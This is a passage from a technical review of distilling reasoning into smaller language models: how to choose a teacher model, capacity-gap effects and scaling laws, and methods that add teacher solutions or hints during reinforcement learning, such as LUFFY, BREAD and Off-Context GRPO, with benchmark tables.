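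The remaining explanation is limited capacity. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had specialised in mathematics, lost much less from long solutions than the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two models are the same size, so parameter count cannot be the whole cause. The learner's existing knowledge of the subject also seems to matter.

### The reply: compare with the untrained learner

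In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the Qwen experiments with Li and colleagues' data and settings, and added each learner's score before distillation. Most of the distilled learners scored below their starting point, so in most cases the original comparison shows which of two teachers lowered the learner's score less.

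They also objected to the filtering. Keeping only problems that both teachers solve is a good way to isolate the quality of the reasoning, but it discards the stronger teacher's main advantage, solving more problems. A few of the original comparisons also had learners larger than their teachers, which a developer who wants a small, cheap model would rarely need.

Kajitsuka and colleagues made three corresponding changes in their own experiments. They used the 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes sorting words and closing nested brackets, on which the teachers' average accuracy exceeded the learners' by more than 30 points before training. Each teacher supplied every solution it got right. The learners had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and all were smaller than their teachers. The researchers counted a capacity-gap effect when the weaker teacher produced better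 small learners than the stronger teacher did, and this advantage shrank or reversed with larger learners.

| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation consistently helped | Of these, tasks with a capacity-gap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | 11 of 15 | 8 |
| Short (Qwen2.5-32B) and long (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 10 of 15 | 2 |
| Gemma-2 9B and 27B | 5 of 5 | 1 |

They conclude that the effect does not consistently dominate. This is a fair reading of the table as a whole, though the first row supports it less well. Each task had only about 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points at 70% accuracy, and most results come from a single run.

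The averages are more informative than the counts. Across all 15 tasks, learners averaged 68.0% with the 72B teacher and 67.5% with the 14B one. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restored the filter, the averages fell to 64.3% and 65.7%, so the filter alone reversed the order. The bracket task shows why. The 72B teacher solved 90 of the task's 150 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49, and their learners' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. With the filter, the difference was 3.25 points, so the stronger teacher's advantage in that task was mostly the number of correct solutions it could supply.

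The reply also weakens the case for *Mix Distillation*, the remedy Li and colleagues proposed, which combines one part long or large-teacher solutions with four parts short or small-teacher ones. A 3-billion-parameter learner had scored 45.9% with the mixture, compared with 43.4% with short solutions alone and 40.3% with long ones alone. Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that the mixed runs used batches ten times as large and therefore made a tenth as many weight updates. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter learner on large-teacher solutions alone, using the same large batches, it matched or beat the mixture. Fewer updates probably helped because they did less harm to an already capable model.

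A small learner still seems able to do better with a weaker teacher when the two teachers solve similar numbers of problems. The advice to avoid the strongest teacher holds up less well. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the stronger teacher's extra data outweighs the weaker teacher's advantage once the stronger one solves about 1.3 times as many training problems, though they base this figure on two tasks.

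Their most useful advice is to check whether distillation helps at all. Distillation was unreliable on three tasks where the teachers led by only 20 to 30 points. On one of these, an object-counting task, a 7-billion-parameter learner's score fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

### Scores that predict a good teacher

Two teachers per comparison is a small sample. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested 11 teachers on five learners, all base models without instruction training. Each teacher wrote long solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each result is averaged over three sets of solutions. The table gives scores averaged over four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers.

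| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
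| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

A teacher's own score was a poor predictor of how well its learner would do. Magistral-Small scored 17 points below GPT-OSS-120B but produced a better learner in all five cases. DeepSeek-R1 was among the best teachers for the 14-billion-parameter learner but fell several points behind for the 3- and 4-billion-parameter ones, as expected from the capacity-gap argument.

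Yang and colleagues stress that the right teacher depends on the learner. Their results also suggest that some teachers suit almost any learner, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking came within a point of the best teacher for every learner they tested, including one more than three times its size.

To predict these results, they use two measures of each token in a teacher's solution. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives it, and its *rank* is its position when the learner's possible tokens are ordered from most to least likely. The *rank-surprisal ratio* of a solution is the sum of its ranks divided by the sum of its surprisals, and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.10 that is the learner's second choice has a rank of 2 and a surprisal of 2.30, so its ratio is 0.87. A token with a probability of 0.001 that ranks 200th has a ratio of 29. The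 ratio therefore favours text that the learner would seldom write but that is still among its top choices.

The ratio's average rank correlation with the learners' final scores was 0.86. Surprisal alone was a worse predictor of those scores. In a sample of six teachers for Qwen2.5-7B, the best was Qwen3-8B, with a surprisal of 0.65 per token, although Magistral-Small was the least surprising, at 0.55. The most surprising was GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36.

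This conflicts with simpler recommendations to choose the teacher whose text is most familiar to the learner. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate rephrase a sample of questions and picks the one whose wording is most probable under the learner, so no solutions need to be generated. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) applies a similar rule within a single solution. The teacher proposes several continuations, and the method adds the one with the lowest perplexity (a measure of average surprisal) under the learner. Both rules will reject very unfamiliar text, but they may also reject text that the learner could have learned from.

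*In Good GRACEs* (2025) combines alignment with the learner and the diversity of the teacher's data in one score. Choosing teachers by this score, rather than choosing the best-performing teacher, improved learners' performance by 7% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH.

### What distillation scaling laws predict

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question where they could control everything, by training both models from scratch on web text. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the learners trained on the teachers' full token probabilities. They measured *cross-entropy*, the average surprisal on held-out text, which is lower for better models. Their fitted law is

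$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of the learner and the teacher, $N_S$ is the learner's size and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the cross-entropy the learner would reach without a teacher, and the remaining symbols are fitted positive constants. The term added to $L_T$ is the learner's error in copying the teacher, which shrinks as the learner gets larger or trains on more data. A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the copying error. Past some point the copying error rises faster than $L_T$ falls, so the learner gets worse, which is the capacity-gap effect. The formula fits the measured results to within about 1%.

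The law predicts that a teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on its cross-entropy. Data from *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) can test this. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers and used each to train a 1.7-billion-parameter learner on 50 billion tokens, with the best mixture of teacher probabilities and ordinary text. Perplexity here is the exponential of cross-entropy. Gains are percentage improvements over the same learner trained without a teacher.

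| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Gain in perplexity | Gain in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 billion | 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 50 billion | 10.3 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 8.0 billion | 80 billion | 8.4 | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 8.3 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 2.8% |

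Teachers with similar perplexity gave similar gains in perplexity despite large differences in size, and the strongest teacher gave slightly smaller gains than mid-strength ones. The law predicts both results. Benchmark accuracy is noisier. A 4.3% relative gain on a baseline of about 40% is less than two percentage points, so the same-size teacher's apparent lead in accuracy deserves little weight.

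The effect also appears at commercial scale. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral got better small models in pretraining by distilling from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3.

Busbridge and colleagues find that, for a fixed amount of data, the best teacher gets stronger as the learner gets larger. When the compute budget must cover training the teacher, running it and training the learner, the best teacher grows with the budget until it is slightly larger than the learner. It then levels off, because running a large teacher over every training token takes a lot of compute. Their results also show that if no teacher exists and the developer wants only one small model, it is better to use the whole budget to train that model directly.

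These results apply only partly to training on written solutions. They come from learners that start from random weights and are measured by cross-entropy on web text, whereas here the learner starts from a capable pretrained model, trains on a few thousand solutions, and is measured by accuracy on reasoning problems. The law supports the general shape of the relationship, but its constants cannot be used to choose between a 7-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter teacher for a 3-billion-parameter learner.

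### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is a mid-sized teacher. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on solutions from the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the same model, using either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the GSM8K training problems. With the easy problems, the 3-billion teacher produced the best learner, which scored 44.0% against 43.2% with the 7-billion teacher. With the hard problems, the 7-billion teacher led by 42.4% to 42.0%. These margins are about 11 and 5 questions on a test of 1,319. The 1.5-billion teacher was clearly worse than the 3-billion one in both cases.

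Cao and colleagues also measured how surprising each teacher's solutions were to the learner. On the hard problems, the strongest teacher's solutions were the least surprising, at 0.340 per token compared with 0.373 for the weakest teacher's, so a stronger teacher isn't always harder to imitate.

Their main proposal is to use increasingly strong teachers in sequence. They sort the training problems from easy to hard, by the number of steps in a reference solution or by the learner's loss. A smaller teacher provides solutions for the easier half and a larger teacher for the harder half. For GSM8K, the teachers had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 0.5-billion-parameter learner started at 41.4%.

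| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3B teacher only | 44.9% |
| 7B teacher only | 44.6% |
| 3B teacher, problems sorted | 45.7% |
| 3B then 7B teacher, problems unsorted | 46.0% |
| 3B then 7B teacher, problems sorted | 48.5% |

Sorting the problems and changing teachers together produced a larger gain than either did alone. When Cao and colleagues gave the easy problems to the larger teacher and the hard ones to the smaller, the benefit mostly disappeared. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter learner scored 56.6% with the method, compared with 55.0% with the better single teacher. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of about one point or less, so the improvements are probably real, though modest. The choice between the two single teachers made almost no difference.

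A third approach is to change the teacher to suit the learner. The direct way is to train the teacher to match the learner's token probabilities for a while, but too much of this training can make the teacher copy the learner's mistakes. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way to teach a 0.5-billion-parameter learner to answer questions about dates. The learner scored 30.2% with the original teacher and 38.5% with a teacher trained for 40 steps. After 80 steps, the teacher's own accuracy had dropped from 59.2% to 43.8%, and its learner scored 29.0%.

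TeacherGRPO instead trains the teacher with GRPO, using a reward with three parts. The first rewards correct answers. The second rewards token probabilities close to the learner's, at first counting only the tokens on which the two models differ most. The third penalizes length, lightly on steps where the models are uncertain and heavily on routine ones. A KL penalty keeps the teacher near its original weights. After this training, the teacher supplies solutions or probabilities in the usual way.

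On four benchmarks covering dates, common sense and science, learners trained on the altered teacher's text averaged 41.1%, compared with 37.4% for those trained on the original teacher's text. Learners trained on token probabilities averaged 45.5% with the altered teacher and 39.2% with the original. The altered teacher itself scored slightly higher than the original, averaging 69.4% compared with 67.9%.

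However, an intermediate teacher of 1.5 billion parameters came close when the learner trained on text. On the two benchmarks where Lei and colleagues compared them, the learner scored 39.3% with this teacher and 40.1% with TeacherGRPO. On MATH, TeacherGRPO raised the learner from 25.6% to 28.1%, but the direct method reached 30.0%. Altering the teacher requires its weights and a separate training run, and Lei and colleagues tested this only on teachers of 1 and 3 billion parameters. For a developer who needs only text, a mid-sized teacher is easier to try first.

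In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) trained a strong model to write text that a weaker model can continue. They had the frozen weaker model write random stretches of each rollout and rewarded only correct results.

### Making the choice

The first figures to collect are the number of training problems each candidate solves and its rescue rate. If one candidate solves many more than the others, its extra solutions will probably outweigh any difficulty the learner has with its style. If the candidates are close, there is no particular reason to prefer the strongest, and the cheapest to run may be the best one to try first.

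A teacher from the learner's own family usually splits text into the same tokens, so its probabilities are easier to use. When the learner uses only the teacher's text, family is a weak guide to which teacher will work best. Yang and colleagues' Llama learner scored 28.2 with a small Qwen teacher and 23.7 with Nemotron-Super, which is derived from Llama. GPT-OSS teachers did poorly with every learner, so a sample of a candidate's solutions is a better guide than its name. The rank-surprisal ratio is one way to score such a sample, and it needs only one pass through the learner.

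No study supports a fixed size ratio between teacher and learner. The useful teachers described here range from less than a third of the learner's size to well over ten times it. For learners with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, it is worth including a mid-sized model among the candidate teachers and short solutions alongside the long ones. Li and colleagues' learners with 7 billion or more parameters did better with long solutions.

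A pilot can then answer most of the remaining questions. It should train a separate copy of the learner on sample solutions from each of two or three candidates, using the same number of updates, and compare the copies with the untrained learner. The test set needs to be large enough to distinguish the learners. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, the difference between two learners has a standard error of about three points, which is as large as many of the effects in this section.

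A developer who plans to do more than train on the teacher's text needs access to its probabilities, which usually rules out closed models. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the developer can map the teacher's probabilities onto the learner's tokens through the bytes they share, as *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* describes. That paper also presents evidence that a teacher's closeness to the learner matters more than its strength in on-policy distillation, so the model that writes the best solutions may not be the best one to score the learner's.

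A model's terms of use can rule it out as a teacher even if it passes every other test. A provider may forbid customers from training other models on its outputs, or forbid it only for competing products, and the licence of an open-weight model may also set conditions. The developer should read the current terms for the exact model and method of access before generating any solutions, and keep a dated copy with the data. Once a learner has trained on a teacher's solutions, the developer can undo this only by going back to an earlier version of the learner's weights.

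## Adding the stronger model's solutions and hints to the training batch

A teacher's solutions can be used for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, or added during it to the same groups as the learner's rollouts. If all the learner's rollouts in a group fail, adding one correct solution lets GRPO learn from that group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LUFFY, the best-known method of this kind.

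### One teacher solution among eight

LUFFY starts from a public set of 94,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues removed solutions longer than 8,192 tokens and those that a checker marked wrong, which left about 45,000 problems with one correct solution each. For each problem, the learner writes seven rollouts, and R1's solution is the eighth. The checker marks all eight, and LUFFY computes advantages over the whole group as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

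| Learner's correct rollouts | Group mean | R1's solution | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.125 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If the learner gets $k$ of its seven rollouts right, the advantage of R1's solution is $(7-k)/8$. When all seven fail, the update pushes hard towards R1's solution, whereas the learner would have learned nothing from GRPO alone. When four succeed, R1's solution has an advantage of $3/8$, the same as each of the learner's own successes. Imitation therefore fades on each problem as the learner improves, without a preset schedule, but it does not fade on problems the learner never solves.

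Adding R1's solution also raises the group mean, which lowers the advantage of each of the learner's own rollouts. If four of seven rollouts were right, each success would get +0.429 and each failure −0.571 without R1's solution, and both values would be slightly lower with it.

### The missing teacher probability and the shaping function

The importance ratio for each token of R1's text should have R1's probability for that token as its denominator, but Yan and colleagues set that probability to 1 throughout. This let them use existing R1 solutions without running R1 to get its probabilities, and it avoided the problem that the two models split text into tokens differently.

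Because LUFFY sets the teacher's probability to 1, the ratio no longer corrects for the difference between the models. Suppose the learner gives a token a probability of 0.3. If the teacher, R1, also gave it 0.3, the true ratio is 1, and if R1 gave it 0.9, the true ratio is 0.33. LUFFY uses 0.3 in both cases. Yan and colleagues prove that training with bounded ratios converges, and argue that the proof still holds with the teacher's probability set to 1. Convergence is a weaker guarantee than reaching the policy that on-policy training would have reached.

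The first version of the method learned quickly and then stalled. The learner's entropy collapsed much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, so its rollouts became less varied. This happened because the ratio, with the teacher's probability set to 1, weights the gradient for each token of R1's solution by the learner's own probability for that token. A token at 0.5 gets 50 times the weight of a token at 0.01. The learner therefore reinforced the parts of R1's text that it would have written anyway and learned little from the unfamiliar parts, which were the reason for using R1.

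The remedy, *policy shaping*, passes the ratio $x$ through the function

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+0.1}, \qquad f'(x)=\frac{0.1}{(x+0.1)^2}$$

The slope $f'$ multiplies each token's weight in the gradient.

| Learner's probability for the token | Weight without shaping | Multiplier | Weight with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
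| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Tokens with a probability below about 0.22 gain weight and the rest lose it. A token with probability 0.5 now gets 1.7 times the weight of a token with probability 0.01, down from 50 times. Yan and colleagues tried constants from 0.05 to 0.5 and got the best scores with 0.1, the value used above.

Shaping helps less with very improbable tokens. At a probability of 0.0001, the shaped weight is only 0.001. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), which concerns teaching models new facts, objects to LUFFY mainly because the ratio falls to nearly zero on unfamiliar answers, which makes the gradient vanish. It proposes Golden-GRPO, which drops the ratio and multiplies the ordinary supervised gradient by the reference answer's advantage. This fits the derivation by Yao and colleagues, in which GRPO's update does not depend on who wrote the answers.

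Supervised fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1, so LUFFY's treatment of R1's text resembles supervised fine-tuning at reduced strength. *MOER* (2026) compares the losses that LUFFY and several similar methods apply to the teacher's text and concludes that all of them are softened forms of supervised training. The learners' output supports this. Yan and colleagues compared their models' solutions to 1,000 new problems with R1's, using BLEU, a score for overlapping wording. The fine-tuned model scored 57.5, the LUFFY model 44.8 and the model trained only by reinforcement learning 8.8.

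### LUFFY's results

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The middle column below averages six mathematics benchmarks, and the last averages three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Oat-Zero, the best earlier method on mathematics | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
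| Both at once, with a supervised loss on R1's text | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues report that LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher than Oat-Zero, but Oat-Zero trained on different problems. On the same problems, LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher than plain reinforcement learning in mathematics and 0.5 points higher in other subjects. It scored 1.9 points higher than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and took 77 hours on eight GPUs compared with 130 hours for that method.

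When the components were tested separately, adding R1's solution without shaping gave 44.4, slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing the clipping from the learner's rollouts raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped when the group contained only the learner's rollouts. The benefit of adding a teacher's solution therefore depended on how the update weighted it.

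LUFFY's other main claim is that it can train a model that reinforcement learning alone cannot. The test model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics than the Qwen model. Yan and colleagues sorted problems by the length of R1's solution, counting those up to 2,000 tokens as easy and those up to 4,000 as hard. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but its training reward fell to zero on the hard set, while LUFFY's reward rose on both. On the six benchmarks, the Llama model scored 13.2 after LUFFY, 9.6 after reinforcement learning and 5.9 after fine-tuning. Meta's instruction-trained version of the same model scored 17.1, so LUFFY kept training from failing but did not produce a competitive model.

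### Later comparisons

LUFFY's advantage over supervised fine-tuning disappeared in a careful re-test. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that two software bugs had weakened the baselines in LUFFY's paper and in several others that copied its set-up. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into parts and add up the parts' gradients before changing the weights. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, one way of doing this passed only the first part's gradient to the optimiser. A smaller bug in another library gave every part equal weight regardless of how many tokens it held. LUFFY ran in different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the larger error weakened only the method it was compared with.

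Limozin and colleagues fixed both bugs and trained on the same problems and R1 solutions. The Llama column leaves out AIME 2025, for which some methods had no score.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, as first reported | 50.1 | 15.8 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| Best of the other four mixed methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
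| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |

Fine-tuning alone beat LUFFY's published score, and adding GRPO widened the lead to 6.9 points. With GRPO cut from 500 steps to 50, the two-stage method still scored 55.6 and used about 55% of LUFFY's computation. In other subjects, the two-stage method scored 59.9, compared with the 57.8 first reported for LUFFY.

The Llama results show why the order matters. After fine-tuning, the model solved about 60% of its training problems when GRPO began, so most groups contained correct solutions to learn from. LUFFY's reward never passed 30% in 500 steps. Each of its groups had one teacher solution and seven rollouts that mostly failed, which gave a model that lacked the basics little help in learning new skills.

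Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY once and each baseline three times. They trained only on mathematics, with two learners of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They did not try adding teacher solutions to the batch after proper fine-tuning, which might still help. Even so, their result changes the baseline that any such method has to beat.

Other groups have had trouble with LUFFY too. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports that its reproduction often did worse than on-policy training and collapsed partway through, and attributes this to the difference between the teacher's text and the learner's own. *RePO* (2026) explains instability on hard problems as a result of forcing the teacher's text into the learner's vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning splits the teacher's text into the learner's tokens in the same way and is far more stable, so the vocabulary mismatch is unlikely to be the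 whole explanation.

A learner that has already trained on the teacher's solutions may gain more from its own. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) continued training the finished LUFFY model, which had scored 50.1. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the score to 48.7, and more LUFFY training gave 50.4. The paper's own method, which stores the learner's correct rollouts and reuses them with LUFFY's shaping function, gave 51.4. The differences are small, but they don't support adding teacher solutions indefinitely.

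### Giving the learner only the start of a solution

Training on a whole solution makes the learner copy every step, including steps it cannot follow. A developer can instead supply the opening of the solution and let the learner generate the rest. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for small learners.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the learner gets each right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so in a group of eight attempts, all eight almost always fail. If the teacher supplies the first eight steps, the learner succeeds a quarter of the time and 90% of groups contain a success. As the learner masters the last steps, the teacher can supply fewer of them.

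BREAD searches for how much of the expert solution to add to the question. It first samples an ordinary group of rollouts from the question alone and uses that group if any rollout is correct. Otherwise it cuts the expert solution into ten parts, adds the first half to the question and samples again. It lengthens this opening if every rollout still fails and shortens it if every rollout succeeds. Once a group contains both successes and failures, BREAD trains on it with the ordinary GRPO update.

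Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on MATH and on NuminaMath-CoT, a harder collection. These are the test accuracies, in percent:

| Learner and problems | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 1.5 billion, NuminaMath | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
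| 3 billion, NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

On MATH, where the expert solutions are short, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did about as well as BREAD. On the harder problems, BREAD was 11 or 12 points ahead, and fine-tuning on the full set made the smallest learner worse. These results are the main evidence against treating Limozin and colleagues' two-stage method as the best choice for every learner. They also agree with Li and colleagues' finding that long solutions suit large learners better than small ones.

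Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that added the whole expert solution to every group as an extra rollout. With the 3-billion-parameter learner on NuminaMath, this version did better than GRPO but worse than BREAD. In a harder test, they took 500 problems that the learner had failed on all three attempts after fine-tuning, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. BREAD's accuracy rose, while that of the other methods barely changed.

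BREAD also needs less expert text. During 300 training steps, it used an expert solution for 36.7% of the NuminaMath samples and 19.1% of the MATH samples. However, the search requires extra rollouts each time a group fails, and some learners may fail even when given most of the solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the expert for simpler solutions in that case, but did not test this.

### Hints, and when to give them

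A hint can also describe the approach conceptually without revealing any of the solution. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, prompted GPT-4o to write such hints for about 94,000 mathematics problems that came with human solutions. Their method, Guide-GRPO, first samples a group of rollouts from the learner on the plain question. It adds the hint only if all of them fail, then samples a second group and computes advantages over both groups together.

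Nath and colleagues tested when to give the hint, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B under three rules. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| When the learner gets a hint | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (plain GRPO) | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| When every rollout fails | 51.0 | 70.2 |
| When fewer than a quarter succeed | 50.5 | 69.9 |
| Always | 41.0 | 60.0 |

When every training question came with a hint, the learner scored more than eight points lower than with plain GRPO and only 2.5 points above its untrained score. Nath and colleagues think that constant help stops the learner from developing its own reasoning. The low score may also have a simpler cause. The learner never practised answering without hints, which is what the test required.

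The choice between the two selective rules matters much less, since they differ by half a point, which is within the noise of these benchmarks. The gain over plain GRPO is also modest. It is 1.7 points on an average that gives the 30 AIME problems of a single year as much weight as the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. If every question counts equally, the gain falls to 1.1 points. With a longer limit on solution length, the 7-billion-parameter learner gained 0.3 points and a 32-billion-parameter learner gained 3.4.

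### Learning under a hint that is absent in use

Hints give the learner help in training that it won't have when users ask it questions. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) calls this the off-context problem and illustrates it with two ways of solving a problem. A shortcut that relies on the hint always works with the hint and never without it. A robust method works, say, 40% of the time with or without the hint. Training that rewards success with the hint moves the learner entirely to the shortcut, so its success rate rises to 100% in training and falls to zero in use.

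BREAD trains in this way, since both the numerator and denominator of its importance ratio include the expert's opening. It can still work if the learner's solutions with and without the opening overlap enough that practice on one improves the other. Zhang and colleagues found that training the 3-billion-parameter learner with 40% of each solution supplied also improved its results on questions without any help. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, and it fails completely in the shortcut example.

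The correction is to change the ratio. If $x$ is the plain question, $g(x)$ is the question with its hint and $y_{<t}$ is the solution so far, Off-Context GRPO uses

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x),\, y_{<t})}$$

Each token's credit is multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the probability the learner would give the token without the hint, which is what matters in use, and the denominator is the probability it gave the token with the hint in view. If the hint raised a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.50, the ratio is 0.1 and the token earns a tenth of the credit. If the hint left the probability unchanged, the token earns full credit.

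Agrawal and colleagues found that using the plain question in both halves of the ratio led to spikes in the gradient and then a collapse in reward, because it treats hinted rollouts as if the learner had written them unaided. Nath and colleagues saw similar instability when they tried it. Guide-GRPO had already used the corrected ratio in 2025, although Agrawal and colleagues present their method as the only one to combine it with hints. Their contribution is an analysis of what the correction does and a comparison with uncorrected methods.

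If the learner's success rate is $p$ on the plain question and $q$ with the hint, the correction, computed over whole responses, multiplies the credit for successes by $p/q$ on average and the penalty for failures by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. Suppose a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50%. The correction then changes the average advantage of successes from +0.5 to +0.01 and that of failures from −0.5 to −0.99. The learner gains almost nothing from the successes that the hint made possible and learns mainly to avoid the failures.

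Nath and colleagues' own theorem supports the same conclusion, because the extra benefit of a hint is proportional to $p$ and is therefore zero on a question the learner could never solve alone. If hinted rollouts have the same average advantage on every question, the benefit for groups of eight is largest at a success rate of about 11%. This suggests that corrected hints speed up learning on questions slightly too hard for the learner and do much less for the hardest ones. In practice, both methods apply the ratio token by token, and many tokens depend more on the solution so far than on the hint, so successes probably receive more credit than the theory for whole responses implies.

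Agrawal and colleagues use the shortest help that produces a success, because shorter hints keep the correction manageable. They show that if each token of a hint can change the logarithm of the learner's next-token probability by at most $\eta$, a hint of $n$ tokens can multiply or divide the ratio by at most $e^{n\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.01$, this limit is a factor of 2.7 for a 100-token hint and about 150 for a 500-token one.

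Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. The help was the first 20% to 100% of each problem's reference solution, so in these runs it did not come from a stronger model. Before training, the fixed version chooses the shortest opening that yields at least one success in eight attempts, and keeps it. The adaptive version chooses again at every step. For comparison, they built their own versions of three uncorrected methods: BREAD; POPE, which also puts part of a solution in the prompt; and PrefixRL, which starts the learner's answer with part of a solution. They repeated the experiment with smaller learners, each with its own set of hard problems. The scores are average pass@1 on three other mathematics benchmarks.

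| Training | 7 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| GRPO without help | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 30.8 | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Without the correction, help improved the largest learner but did little or nothing for the two smaller ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that only larger models can handle the mismatch between training with help and working without it. The results suggest this, but those for the two smaller learners come from single runs, and POPE scored slightly higher than GRPO at every size. Much of the corrected method's lead at 7 billion parameters comes from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, where scores varied by two or three points between runs.

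The gains were mostly in reliability. For the largest learner, average pass@16 was 51.4% with the fixed method, up from 49.6% with GRPO, but it fell slightly for both smaller learners. Even on the 595 training problems, the largest learner's pass@16 reached only 14.8%, compared with 7.0% for GRPO without help, so most of the problems it had previously failed remained unsolved.

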